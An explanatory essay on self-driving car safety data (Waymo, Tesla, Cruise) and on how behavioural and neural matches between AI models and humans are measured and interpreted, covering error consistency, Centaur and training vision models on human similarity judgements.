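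Tesla's evidence has the same limitation. Andrej Karpathy, then its head of AI, said in 2021 that the new system without radar significantly outperformed the old one. IEEE Spectrum reported that Tesla had also trained the new system on more than 1.5 petabytes of video, so some of the improvement may have come from the training. That video came with radar data and human labels, so radar had helped to train the new system.

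The best argument for several sensors is that they are unlikely to fail together. If cameras and radar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and their failures are unrelated, both will miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. If the same conditions cause both to fail, the benefit is much smaller. Cameras and lidar both work poorly in thick fog, for example, so adding radar to cameras helps more there than adding lidar.

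### Waymo's safety record

Waymo's latest figures compare its crashes up to June 2026 with those expected of average human drivers covering the same distance in the same places. The miles come from Phoenix (92.1 million), the San Francisco Bay Area (82.4 million), Los Angeles (67.1 million), Austin (21.1 million) and Atlanta (8.6 million). Waymo's cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against 3.77 for the human benchmark, which is 82% fewer. They had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The reduction in injury crashes varied with the type of crash:

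| Injury crashes | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| One vehicle alone | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Its human benchmark is less certain, because drivers don't report every crash to the police. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower.

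Other weaknesses are harder to correct. The benchmark leaves out freeways and does not account for the time of day. It also represents average drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, because nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive. Waymo pools data from every version of its hardware and software, and has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

An independent study found a smaller but still large advantage. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied crashes from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. Companies had to report even trivial bumps, so the researchers read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. By this standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. The judgements were subjective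 and relied on descriptions written by the companies, but at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each one.

The size of Waymo's advantage over human drivers depends on the method and the city. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports on a study of about 50 million driverless miles and only 64 Waymo crashes. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figures for San Francisco show 90% fewer injury crashes. The two analyses cover different years and kinds of crash, and only Waymo's adjusts for which parts of a city its cars use. Both support the conclusion that Waymo's cars crash less than the average driver on city streets.

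### What Tesla has published

Nobody can yet make the same comparison for Tesla, because US regulators require companies to report crashes but not how far their driverless cars have travelled. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but IIHS points out that the other companies don't, so their crash rates are unknown.

In July 2026, Tesla's head of AI said that the company's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with no notable incidents (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). This distance is too short to establish much. At Waymo's benchmark rate, average human drivers would have had about 1.4 injury crashes in 380,000 miles, and their chance of having none is e^(−1.4), or about one in four. Tesla also decides which incidents count as "notable".

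There is far more data on FSD in Tesla's ordinary cars, but the crash rate there depends on the supervising driver as well as the software. Tesla says the system has about nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), by a pseudonymous critic of the company, disputes Tesla's methods. In its count of federal reports, airbag-deployment crashes of Teslas using driver assistance rose to 414 off the highway and 536 on it in the first nine months of 2026, up 186% and 160% from the year before. Those counts don't give a crash rate without the miles driven. City driving, which is harder, had also grown from 36% to 42% of FSD's miles.

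Better evidence could come soon. Lambert (2026) reported in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Tesla's robotaxis drove further than Waymo's in Austin during one week of October 2026, although Waymo drove about seven times as far nationally. If Tesla published its mileage and full crash reports, researchers could compare the two companies in the same city.

Even that comparison wouldn't show whether lidar and radar make cars safer, because the companies also differ in their software, training data, maps and rules about where and when their cars may drive. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads that it has already mapped. The cars can also get advice from remote staff. Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers shows even less about the effect of the sensors, because the cars never get tired or drunk.

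TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) calls it unexpected that a higher share of Waymo's crashes than of people's happened in the dark, although lidar and radar don't need daylight. A taxi that works through the night will have more of its crashes at night even if it drives equally well at all hours, so this result isn't evidence against the sensors. To find out what the sensors contribute, engineers would have to train the same system with and without them and test both versions on the same roads.

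### Being predictable to other people

A car can sense the road in any way that works, because other road users never see its sensor data. But they watch how it moves and have to guess what it will do next.

*Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the legal rules of the road from the social ones. The law forbids a driver changing lanes in heavy traffic from hitting anyone, but it doesn't explain how to get others to open a gap. Drivers manage this by edging over, slowing down or waving someone through. Because most drivers share these habits, others can tell what they intend. A car that always waits exactly three seconds at a stop sign, or hesitates between going and giving way, may leave other drivers unsure what it is doing. Wang and colleagues stress that they aren't suggesting cars should break the law.

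The crash data give some reason to doubt that Waymo's cars confuse people very often. If they did, we might expect other drivers to run into the back of them unusually often. Teoh and colleagues found that this happened 40% less often per mile than it does to human drivers. Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often. Some gap between the two figures is to be expected, because drivers have more control over hitting the car in front than over being hit from behind. But front-to-rear crashes still make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, so its safety depends a great deal on how the drivers behind behave.

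A crash in San Francisco in 2023 shows the harm a driverless car can do when it doesn't act as a person would. Another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, which General Motors owned. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her underneath it. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, but a person who had just seen someone fall in front of the car would almost certainly have stayed put and looked. Teoh and colleagues say the car probably injured her further, and that the crash was one of two that damaged public confidence enough to shut down driverless programmes.

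The car was at fault because it didn't act on the possibility that there might be a person under it, which any driver would have understood. Giving it that understanding was more important than making it drive like a person.

### Speeding past schools

Human drivers are predictable partly because they share bad habits, and a car that learns from them may pick up those habits. A possible example is a petition NHTSA received on 23 September 2026, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the posted speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied links to three videos and reported no crashes or injuries. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records that it opened an evaluation on 9 October, covering about 1,000 cars. In mid-October, NHTSA had not decided whether to grant the request for a full investigation.

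If it is true, the cars might have copied drivers who speed past schools, but they might also have misread the signs or failed to work out that the zone was active at that hour. Claims Journal had reported in September that a Belgian safety group found that Tesla's supervised system often misreads speed limits. School zones are also difficult because nothing in view may show that the car is still inside one. In the 2021 interview, they came up as an example of something a driver has to remember as a concept. The cause matters because better sign reading won't fix a habit learned from human drivers.

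Human habits are the wrong guide to speed here, because the limit exists to stop people driving too fast for children's safety. A car that speeds along with the traffic may be easier for the driver behind to predict, but a child at the kerb also has to judge its speed, and is much worse at it. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car going at 30 miles per hour has more than twice the braking distance of one going at 20.

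According to Claims Journal, Waymo's cars have also failed to slow or stop fully for school buses, which led to a recall and to investigations by NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board. The fact that some human drivers also pass stopped school buses doesn't excuse a car that does.

### Which habits to copy

Markkula and Dogar (2022), in *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving*, suggest deciding which human driving habits matter by asking how far an engineer could simplify each one before other road users' encounters with the car turned out differently. A simple program will do for following another car, provided that it keeps its speed and braking within the usual human range. Merging demands much more, because the car has to pursue a steady goal, use its indicators and lane position to signal what it is about to do, and respond when others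 signal to it. Markkula and Dogar present these requirements as hypotheses and say that only experiments can show which matter most.

Faster reactions can make a car more likely to be hit from behind. Suppose a car is travelling at 13 metres per second, about 30 miles per hour, with another 10 metres behind it at the same speed. If the first car brakes at its maximum of 8 metres per second squared, it stops in about 11 metres. The driver behind brakes just as hard but takes a second to react, so the second car needs about 24 metres to stop. It has only 21, and the cars collide. If the first car brakes at 3 metres per second squared instead, the driver behind has plenty of room. A self-driving car should still brake hard for a child, but when it can, it should use its quick reactions to start slowing earlier and more gently.

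The case for making cars like human drivers is therefore strongest where other people have to respond to the car, as in merging, giving way and slowing down. It is weak for sensors, attention and reaction time, where the car can outperform people as long as it allows for human limits. Where the law protects someone from drivers' usual behaviour, as in a school zone, the car should follow the law.

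A self-driving car also has to account for human faults, such as distraction, that it shouldn't have itself. Markkula and Dogar warn that if it predicts other drivers with a model in which nobody reacts late or brakes too hard, it won't drive defensively enough.

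## What a match with human behaviour shows

A self-driving car's model of other drivers only needs to predict what they will do. Psychologists who model people usually also want to know how people reach their decisions. They often judge a model by how closely its behaviour matches people's, so they need to know how much such a match can reveal about the process behind the behaviour.

### From equal accuracy to equal errors

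Two observers who each name 90% of pictures correctly may find quite different pictures hard. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed comparing observers picture by picture, using a measure called error consistency. It first works out how often the two would agree by chance. If their accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors are unrelated, then

expected agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

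The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong. Error consistency, or κ (kappa), is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers at 90% should agree on 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%, of items by chance. If they actually agree on 86%, κ is 0.04 ÷ 0.18, or 0.22. For 100 pictures, the numbers look like this:

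| | By chance | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81 | 83 |
| Only the first wrong | 9 | 7 |
| Only the second wrong | 9 | 7 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 3 |

The observers now share three errors instead of one, although their agreement has risen by only four points. A κ of 1 means that they err on exactly the same items, and a κ of 0 means that their errors overlap no more than expected by chance. The measure does not distinguish between wrong answers, so two observers count as agreeing if one calls a bear a dog and the other calls it a car.

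In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) found that when two observers are equally accurate, κ can be read as the share of items on which one would have to copy the other's result, answering independently on the rest, to produce the same consistency. A κ of 0.22 is equivalent to copying on 22% of items.

This reading is unreliable when the accuracies differ, because the gap limits how high κ can go, and a low score may show only that the model is better at the task. Suppose a person is right on 75% of pictures and a model on 95%. Even if the person also misses every picture the model misses, they agree on only 80%, against 72.5% expected by chance, and κ is 0.27. A model that makes no errors scores 0 against anyone who makes some.

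### How closely current models share human errors

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann applied the measure to pictures like the cat with elephant skin. The average κ was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between ResNet-50 and a person. CORnet-S was built with feedback loops like those in the visual system, and its designers had called it the best model of the part of the primate brain that recognises objects. Yet its κ was 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50, so its errors were much more like an ordinary network's than a person's.

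Differences in accuracy probably account for some of the gap between networks and people. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared networks with answers decoded from monkeys' brain activity. It found a κ of 0.13 between networks and monkeys, and 0.22 between monkeys.

Newer models come closer to people. *More Accurate, Less Human* tested 45 models in August 2026 on 80 black silhouettes, which ten people had also tried to name. These are some of the results:

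| Observer | Correct | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.453 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.5% | 0.431 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 0.319 |
| ResNet-50 | 73.8% | 0.315 |

Of the 34 models that were more accurate than people, only four matched people's consistency with one another. Accuracy can't fully explain the scores, since Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were equally accurate but scored differently. Newer versions don't always err more like people either. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 scored 0.329 and 0.389, well below Opus 4.6.

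Eighty pictures are too few to rank individual models, though. Klein and colleagues calculated that even with 400 pictures, the margin of uncertainty around κ spans about 0.2, and they recommend at least 1,000. When they reanalysed an older comparison of 52 vision models, they couldn't reliably separate neighbouring models in the ranking, but the broader finding that people were more consistent with one another than models were with people still held. *LAION-C* (2025), which tests models on images unlike those they trained on, also found that models and people behaved quite differently, with κ between 0.15 and 0.45.

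### Why a mismatch is stronger evidence than a match

Geirhos and colleagues argue that similar errors are necessary for two systems to have the same strategy, but not sufficient.

"Necessary" is slightly too strong. Two pupils may multiply 47 by 36 with the same steps and still make different mistakes, because one misremembers 7 times 6 as 48 or has a lapse of attention. Among the ten people who named the silhouettes, κ ranged from 0.150 to 0.812 across pairs, although they presumably all recognise objects in much the same way. A model's score therefore has to be compared with the scores people get with one another, not with 1. If it is clearly lower, and accuracy doesn't explain the gap, the model is probably processing the pictures differently, whether in its steps or in what it has learned.

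A match with human behaviour is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because systems that work differently can still do badly on the same items. Almost any observer, for example, will do worse on a blurred picture than a sharp one. Suppose a model is equally likely to work as people do or not, and its errors have a 90% chance of closely matching human errors if it does and a 60% chance if it doesn't. A match then raises the probability that it works as people do from 50% to only 60%, while a mismatch lowers it to 20%.

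The 60% matters most here. If a different mechanism would almost never produce the match, the match is good evidence of a shared mechanism. So an odd shared error, such as the same wrong answer to an easy question, is stronger evidence than a shared difficulty with blurred pictures.

### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could be typed in an hour. Their machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and types the next line. It would do as well as a person in an hour of Turing's imitation game, but Block thought it was obviously no more intelligent than a toaster, because all the intelligence in its replies came from the programmers.

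One reply is that nobody could build the machine. If an interrogator had only 1,000 sensible things to type at each turn, a conversation of 30 turns could go 10⁹⁰ ways, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block accepted that the machine was impractical, but he was attacking the idea that intelligence simply is the capacity to converse sensibly, and for that he only needed the machine to be possible in principle.

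The computer scientist Stuart Shieber later used the size of the table to argue for Turing's game. No real machine could store the table, so a machine that passes a long enough conversational test must be using a more compact method than looking up stored replies. This seems right, and it means behaviour across a very wide range of conditions can rule out some mechanisms in practice.

Others accept this consequence and say that a machine that could converse about anything would be intelligent, however it did so. But even they would have to agree that it doesn't work as people do, so perfect agreement in behaviour doesn't guarantee a shared mechanism.

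A language model with 70 billion weights is far too small to be Block's machine, which looks up its replies in a complete table. But the model could still be using any more compact procedure, and the human procedure is only one of these. Some of the others would be shortcuts that work only on the kinds of question a researcher happened to ask.

### Centaur and the psychology experiments

Centaur is the most ambitious attempt so far to match human behaviour. Binz, Akata and colleagues describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They made it by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on text versions of 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 participants made more than 10 million choices. In one experiment, participants repeatedly chose between slot machines whose payouts they had to discover. The researchers kept Llama's original weights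 fixed and added a small number of new ones, equal to 0.15% of the total, which they trained to predict only what participants did, not the instructions or the rest of the text.

Each model's score is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual response, averaged over responses, so lower is better. A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 64%, and 0.58 to 56%. The specialised models in the last column are psychologists' mathematical theories of particular tasks.

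| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task, with magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot-machine task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

Centaur predicted people's behaviour better than the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments. When it played some of the games, it explored and learned much as participants had. In another test it predicted people's choices with 64% accuracy but an artificial agent's with only 35%, and participants had also been worse at predicting the agent. Its internal representations predicted brain scans better than Llama's did, although it had not been trained on brain data.

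These results are impressive, particularly on unfamiliar tasks, but researchers dispute what they show about the mind. Binz and colleagues call Centaur a step towards a unified theory of cognition, and leave turning it into one for later. Orr and colleagues (2025) reply in *Not Even Wrong* that it leads away from such a theory, towards a "unified model of behavior sans cognition". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly objects to treating reproduced behaviour as a sign of shared mechanisms, and suggests that other approaches could get the same results without explaining anything.

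A result in Binz and colleagues' own paper supports the critics on this point. Participants chose between two products after seeing four experts' ratings of them. The researchers used another language model and Centaur's predictions to find a simple rule for these choices, which averages the strategies of counting the good ratings and trusting the best expert. On a standard measure of fit, where lower is better, the rule scored 71.7 and Centaur 72.5. A short formula and a network with 70 billion weights can't both be the mechanism in people's heads, but the choices alone hardly distinguish them. Centaur was still useful for showing how much of the behaviour was predictable, and so how much the earlier theories had failed to capture.

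Other critics suspect that Centaur takes shortcuts. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) describes studies by Xie and Zhu and by Liu and Ding in which Centaur kept most of its accuracy when the researchers removed the instructions or left only the participant's earlier choices. A model that predicts the next choice without a description of the task can't be doing the task as the participant did.

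Oh and Gobet tested this criticism more widely by training fourteen smaller models on Centaur's data. They removed parts of the text given to eight of these models in 27 experiments and measured how much of the models' advantage over guessing remained. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of that advantage. When the researchers also replaced what participants saw and were told with placeholders such as "a shape", the models did worse than guessing, and they did worse still with only the earlier choices. The shortcut that Xie and Zhu found therefore exists in some tasks but isn't typical.

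This answers the crudest version of the criticism for models like Centaur, but not for Centaur itself. Part of the collapse may also have occurred because text full of placeholders is unlike anything the models had trained on. And a model can use the right information without processing it as people do. Oh and Gobet themselves say that these models "commit to no architecture and no mechanism".

### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

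Researchers often compare several models with human data and treat the one that fits best as the closest to the human mechanism. They can test this method on cases where they already know the answer. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, ran such a test with 20 vision models and a task in which people see three pictures and pick the odd one out.

The test had four steps:

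1. They adjusted each model to fit about 4.5 million human choices, by letting it reweight and mix the features in its representations.
2. They added enough randomness to make its choices as variable as people's.
3. They used one model to generate artificial choices, as if it were the human participants.
4. They fitted all 20 models to those choices from scratch and checked whether the one that had generated them came first.

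With a few thousand choices, the method found the right model less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% for picking at random. With 100,000, a typical size for a small experiment of this kind, it was right less than half the time, and even with 4.2 million it was right less than 80% of the time. The mistakes followed a pattern, with one model, a version of CLIP, repeatedly coming first on choices that other models had generated.

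The trouble comes largely from letting each model reweight its features. This adjustment makes each model fit people better but makes the models more alike, so researchers can no longer use the data to tell them apart. When Avitan and Golan allowed less adjustment, the models were easier to identify but predicted people less well. On the real human choices, several fully adjusted models came close to the best possible score, and none was significantly better than all the others.

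Identifying the right model is harder still in a real study, because the human mechanism is probably not among the candidates. The exact percentages come from these 20 models and this task, and Avitan and Golan don't claim that they carry over to brain data. But anyone who reports that a model fits human behaviour best should first check that the method would identify the right model if it were among the candidates.

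### Predicting a brain from a model, and a model from a brain

Comparing a model's representations with brain activity might seem to avoid these problems, since it looks past behaviour. Researchers usually record how neurons respond to a set of pictures and measure how well the model's features predict those responses. *Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026) also tested how well the model's features could be predicted from neurons in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. The study used 1,320 pictures of subjects such as bears, faces and cars, according to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026).

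Models predicted neurons much better than the reverse. Suppose a network has 100 features, ten of which correspond to things the neurons respond to. A researcher can predict the neurons from those ten and ignore the rest, so the network scores well. But the neurons carry no information about the other 90, so prediction in the opposite direction mostly fails. The usual score never penalises a model for representing things that the brain doesn't.

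Two monkeys' neural responses predicted each other about equally well, so the asymmetry isn't just a by-product of recording from neurons. Muzellec and Kar also sorted a network's units into those it shares with the monkeys and those it doesn't, and found that the shared units were relevant to behaviour.

The imbalance can change with training. In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) trained a network to concentrate its representations in fewer dimensions. Neurons could then predict 29% of the variation in the network's features, up from 12%, but the network predicted the neurons less well. It isn't clear that this made the network more like a brain, because a network that represents fewer things has less variation that neurons could fail to predict. The study also covered only one kind of network,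 one layer and one set of recordings.

Two sources can predict a person's brain responses equally well but capture different parts of them. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) compared pairs of sources whose predictions were almost equally accurate. When both sources were other people's brains, they captured much the same parts of the response, but the parts differed more when at least one source was a model.

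Some researchers dispute that a model must sacrifice the right mechanism to predict well. When comparing a model with a brain, *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) allows only the kind of adjustments that convert one animal's responses into another's. With this restriction, the same brain area in different animals still matched closely, while different areas remained distinct. This is a promising way to prevent too much adjustment, because the limit is based on how much real brains vary. It makes a match more informative, though other mechanisms might still produce it.

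### Tests that separate mechanisms

The best way to make a match more informative is to test cases where different mechanisms would give different results. If two models give the same answer on 95 of 100 pictures, only the other five can show which is closer to people. Avitan and Golan recommend choosing pictures on which the models disagree, or of a kind the models have not seen.

Oh and Gobet found that models with nearly identical scores on familiar experiments can differ much more on new ones. On experiments from the training data, eight of their models scored between 0.509 and 0.537, and a model with 600 million weights could match their reproduction of Centaur, which had 70 billion. On eighteen new experiments, the same eight models' scores ranged from 0.788 to 1.033.

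They also shuffled the order of the earlier trials. In the odd-one-out task, each set of pictures is independent of the last, so the order shouldn't matter, and the trained models' predictions barely changed. In a task where people choose between money now and more money later, each offer depends on the previous answer, and the predictions did change. If the models had always relied on the sequence of choices, their predictions would have changed in the odd-one-out task too.

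Intervention is more direct. Researchers can suppress part of a network and see whether its answers change as their explanation predicts, as they did with addition. They can't do this to a person's brain in the same way, but they can interfere with the task. Someone multiplying 47 by 36 has to keep a partial product in mind, so having to remember a telephone number at the same time should cause more additional mistakes than it would with 50 × 20. A model that looks up stored products has no partial product to keep, so reducing its working memory should affect both calculations equally. If the reduction impaired the model on the same calculations and in the same way as the telephone number impairs people, that would be much better evidence of a shared procedure than any number of matching answers.

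Binz and colleagues hope to examine Centaur's internals for hypotheses about how people process information, which psychologists could then test in new experiments on people.

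## What models gain and lose by being more human-like

Engineers may make a model more human-like in the hope that it will work better, rather than to learn about people. They have tested this idea most thoroughly in vision, by training networks to judge similarity the way people do and then testing them on other tasks.

### The odd-one-out task

To find out what someone considers similar, psychologists show three pictures and ask which one doesn't belong. The two left over are the pair that person considers most similar. In one example from *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025), people and vision models both remove a birthday cake shown with a tapir and a sheep. In another, with a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people remove the starfish, but most vision models remove the cat because they rely more on superficial features such as background colour and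 texture.

Nobody has to put the question to the network in words. Researchers take its representation of each picture, calculate how similar each pair is, and treat the picture outside the closest pair as the network's choice. They can also turn the similarities into probabilities:

P(cat is the odd one out) = e^(fox–starfish) ÷ [e^(fox–starfish) + e^(fox–cat) + e^(cat–starfish)]

Suppose a network's similarity scores are 3 for fox and starfish, 2 for fox and cat, and 1 for cat and starfish. The network then picks the cat as the odd one out with a probability of 67%, the starfish with 24% and the fox with 9%. To make the network more human-like, training has to raise the similarity between the fox and the cat until the starfish is the most likely choice.

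### Teaching networks from human judgements

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, did this for a range of vision models. They worked in four steps:

1. They started with 4.7 million odd-one-out choices that 12,340 people had made about pictures of 1,854 objects.
2. They fitted a teacher to these choices. This was a large existing vision model whose weights they left alone, with a small adapter on top that stretched and rotated its representations. The adapter learned how divided people were as well as what they chose.
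3. They used the teacher to generate judgements about 10 million new sets of three, drawn from more than a million ImageNet photographs.
4. They retrained other models, the students, to match the teacher's probabilities, with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights.

The adapter raised the teacher's agreement with people from 44% to 62%. Guessing would score 33%, and because people disagree with one another, no model could score much above 67%.

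The teacher is useful because the human choices cover fewer than 2,000 pictures, and a large network trained directly on so few soon fits their peculiarities and loses some of what it learned earlier. In the appendix to an earlier version of the paper, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) report that direct training nearly always left a model worse at classifying ImageNet photographs from one example than it was before.

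The researchers then tested the students on new choices from 473 people. They also trained a second set of students from the same teacher without its adapter, so that these students learned nothing from the human choices. On sets that mixed broadly different kinds of thing, the students agreed with the majority of people this often:

| Student | Before retraining | Teacher without human judgements | Teacher with human judgements |
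|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 36% | 56% | 68% |
| SigLIP | 47% | 52% | 68% |
| DINOv2 | 57% | 49% | 69% |

An individual agreed with the majority of the other people 62% of the time. A model that predicts the most common answer will agree with the majority more often than a person with their own opinions, so the student models' higher scores don't make them more human than people. The retrained models also became unsure about the sets that people spent the longest on.

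### Learning from one example

More human-like representations were often more useful too. In one test, the researchers gave each model one labelled picture per class and asked it to classify the rest. The more human-like representations improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, and raised DINOv2's accuracy on pet breeds 2.7-fold.

Lizards are an example of why this might happen. ViT-B originally represented them as close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. After retraining, it represented them as close to other animals. If the only example of "animal" is a lizard, the retrained model is more likely to classify a dog as an animal and a cucumber as not an animal.

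The retrained models also performed better when conditions changed. In one test, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise dogs from some breeds, such as Dalmatians, and tested it on others, such as poodles. The retrained models did better across four datasets of this kind. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that tend to fool networks but not people, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

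Not every model improved on every test. SigLIP got slightly worse at recognising corrupted photographs and artistic renderings. SigLIP2, a newer and stronger model, usually got better at learning from a few examples, but it barely improved or got slightly worse on altered versions of ImageNet.

The most important comparison is with the students that learned from the teacher without human judgements, because it shows how much of the benefit came from people. These students did nearly as well as the others at learning from one example. Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that the improvement came largely from the teacher and their method of transferring its knowledge. Human judgements added a small but statistically reliable gain. "32 of 40" is therefore a fair measure of the whole procedure, but it greatly overstates what a model gains from being more human-like.

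### Similarity changes with context

A fixed representation can't fully match human similarity judgements, because these depend on what else people are looking at. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of choosing the odd one out from pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model that ignores context picks the dog, because the canoe and the cart are both vehicles. When a picture of a deer is shown alongside the three, people pick the canoe, because the other two pictures both contain animals.

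Their model uses the context picture to decide how much each feature should count. A simplified version has two features, "animal" and "vehicle". The dog has only the first, the canoe only the second and the cart both. The similarity of two pictures is the total weight of the features they share:

| | Vehicle counts double | Animal counts double |
|---|---|---|
| Canoe and cart | 2 | 1 |
| Dog and cart | 1 | 2 |
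| Dog and canoe | 0 | 0 |
| Odd one out | Dog | Canoe |

The deer moves the model from the first column to the second. Adding context improved predictions of human choices by up to 15%. It helped even the models that Muttenthaler and colleagues had already retrained, so those models had learned something like an average of human judgements over many contexts. Born and colleagues measured only how well their model predicts people, and it is an open question whether context also makes a model better at other work.

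### Which judgements help with which tasks

The benefit depends on what people were judging. In *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) retrained models on people's judgements of 20,000 sets of computer-generated pictures. For each set, people had said which of two variations looked more like an original. The pictures in a set usually showed the same kind of thing but differed in pose, layout, colour or the number of objects.

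| Task | Comparisons in which retraining helped |
|---|---|
| Counting objects | 35 of 36 |
| Estimating depth | 27 of 36 |
| Dividing a picture into objects and background | 16 of 20 |

But the retrained models got worse at classifying natural photographs, the kind of task on which Muttenthaler and colleagues' method improved performance. The two results are compatible because people who compare pictures of the same kind of thing reveal how much layout and number matter to them, but little about what makes a lizard an animal. Sundaram and colleagues suspect that the models got better at counting because the images in many of their sets differed in the number of objects. A designer who wants a model to count should therefore collect judgements in which number matters, and shouldn't expect a more human-like model to be better at everything.

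Changes that make a model more accurate can also make it less human-like. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) found that vision transformers perceived image distortions less like people do when they were larger, trained for longer or trained with stronger data augmentation, all of which usually improve classification.

Being human-like is one way for a model to learn quickly, but there are others. In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) compared 491 vision models and found that those most like people and those least like them both learned better from a few examples than those in between. Because the study compared different models, it doesn't show that a particular model would get worse before it got better if engineers gradually made it more human-like.

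Models may even become more human-like as a result of learning quickly. In *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026) trained a network on thousands of small tasks, such as picking out kitchen objects. The network had to work out each task from a short series of pictures. The training used no data on human behaviour, yet the resulting representations predicted people's odd-one-out choices better than the original representations did. A network trained on the same tasks without having to work out each one afresh was usually less human-like.

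The experiment had some human influence, because its tasks came from concepts inside CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions that people wrote. But it suggests that designers who want models to learn quickly could train for that directly and make them somewhat more human-like as a by-product.

### Features that people can interpret

Some designers want human-like representations because they hope people will find them easier to understand. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested this on six vision models in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. From each model they extracted features, which are patterns of activity that respond to particular things in a picture. They showed participants nine pictures that strongly activated a feature, with heatmaps of where it responded, then asked them to click where it would respond in a new picture. In a separate task, participants described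 the feature in words. The researchers analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people.

On the clicking task, where chance is 50, the scores were:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labelled photographs | 86.0 |
| ViT-S, a smaller version | 80.3 |
| CLIP | 79.7 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 |

The last four are foundation models, which developers train on huge datasets for general use. People found the features of all four harder to interpret than those of ViT-B, a model of the same size. Models that performed better on standard vision tasks didn't have more interpretable features, though they didn't reliably have less interpretable ones either.

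Models that agreed more with people about broad categories tended to be more interpretable, with a correlation of 0.84 on the odd-one-out choices that Muttenthaler and colleagues used for their teacher model. Agreement about fine visual detail did not correlate with interpretability. The comparison covered only six models, so one unusual model could change the result, and on a second set of broad judgements the correlation was 0.71, which was not statistically significant. Features that responded to a small area of the picture were also easier to interpret, and this relationship was stronger.

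Retraining a model and measuring the effect gives better evidence. *Does human-alignment benefit interpretability?* compared DINOv2 with a version retrained on human similarity judgements and found the retrained version significantly more interpretable. Its features were more localised but "less visually rich", so the model may have become easier to understand partly because it represents less.

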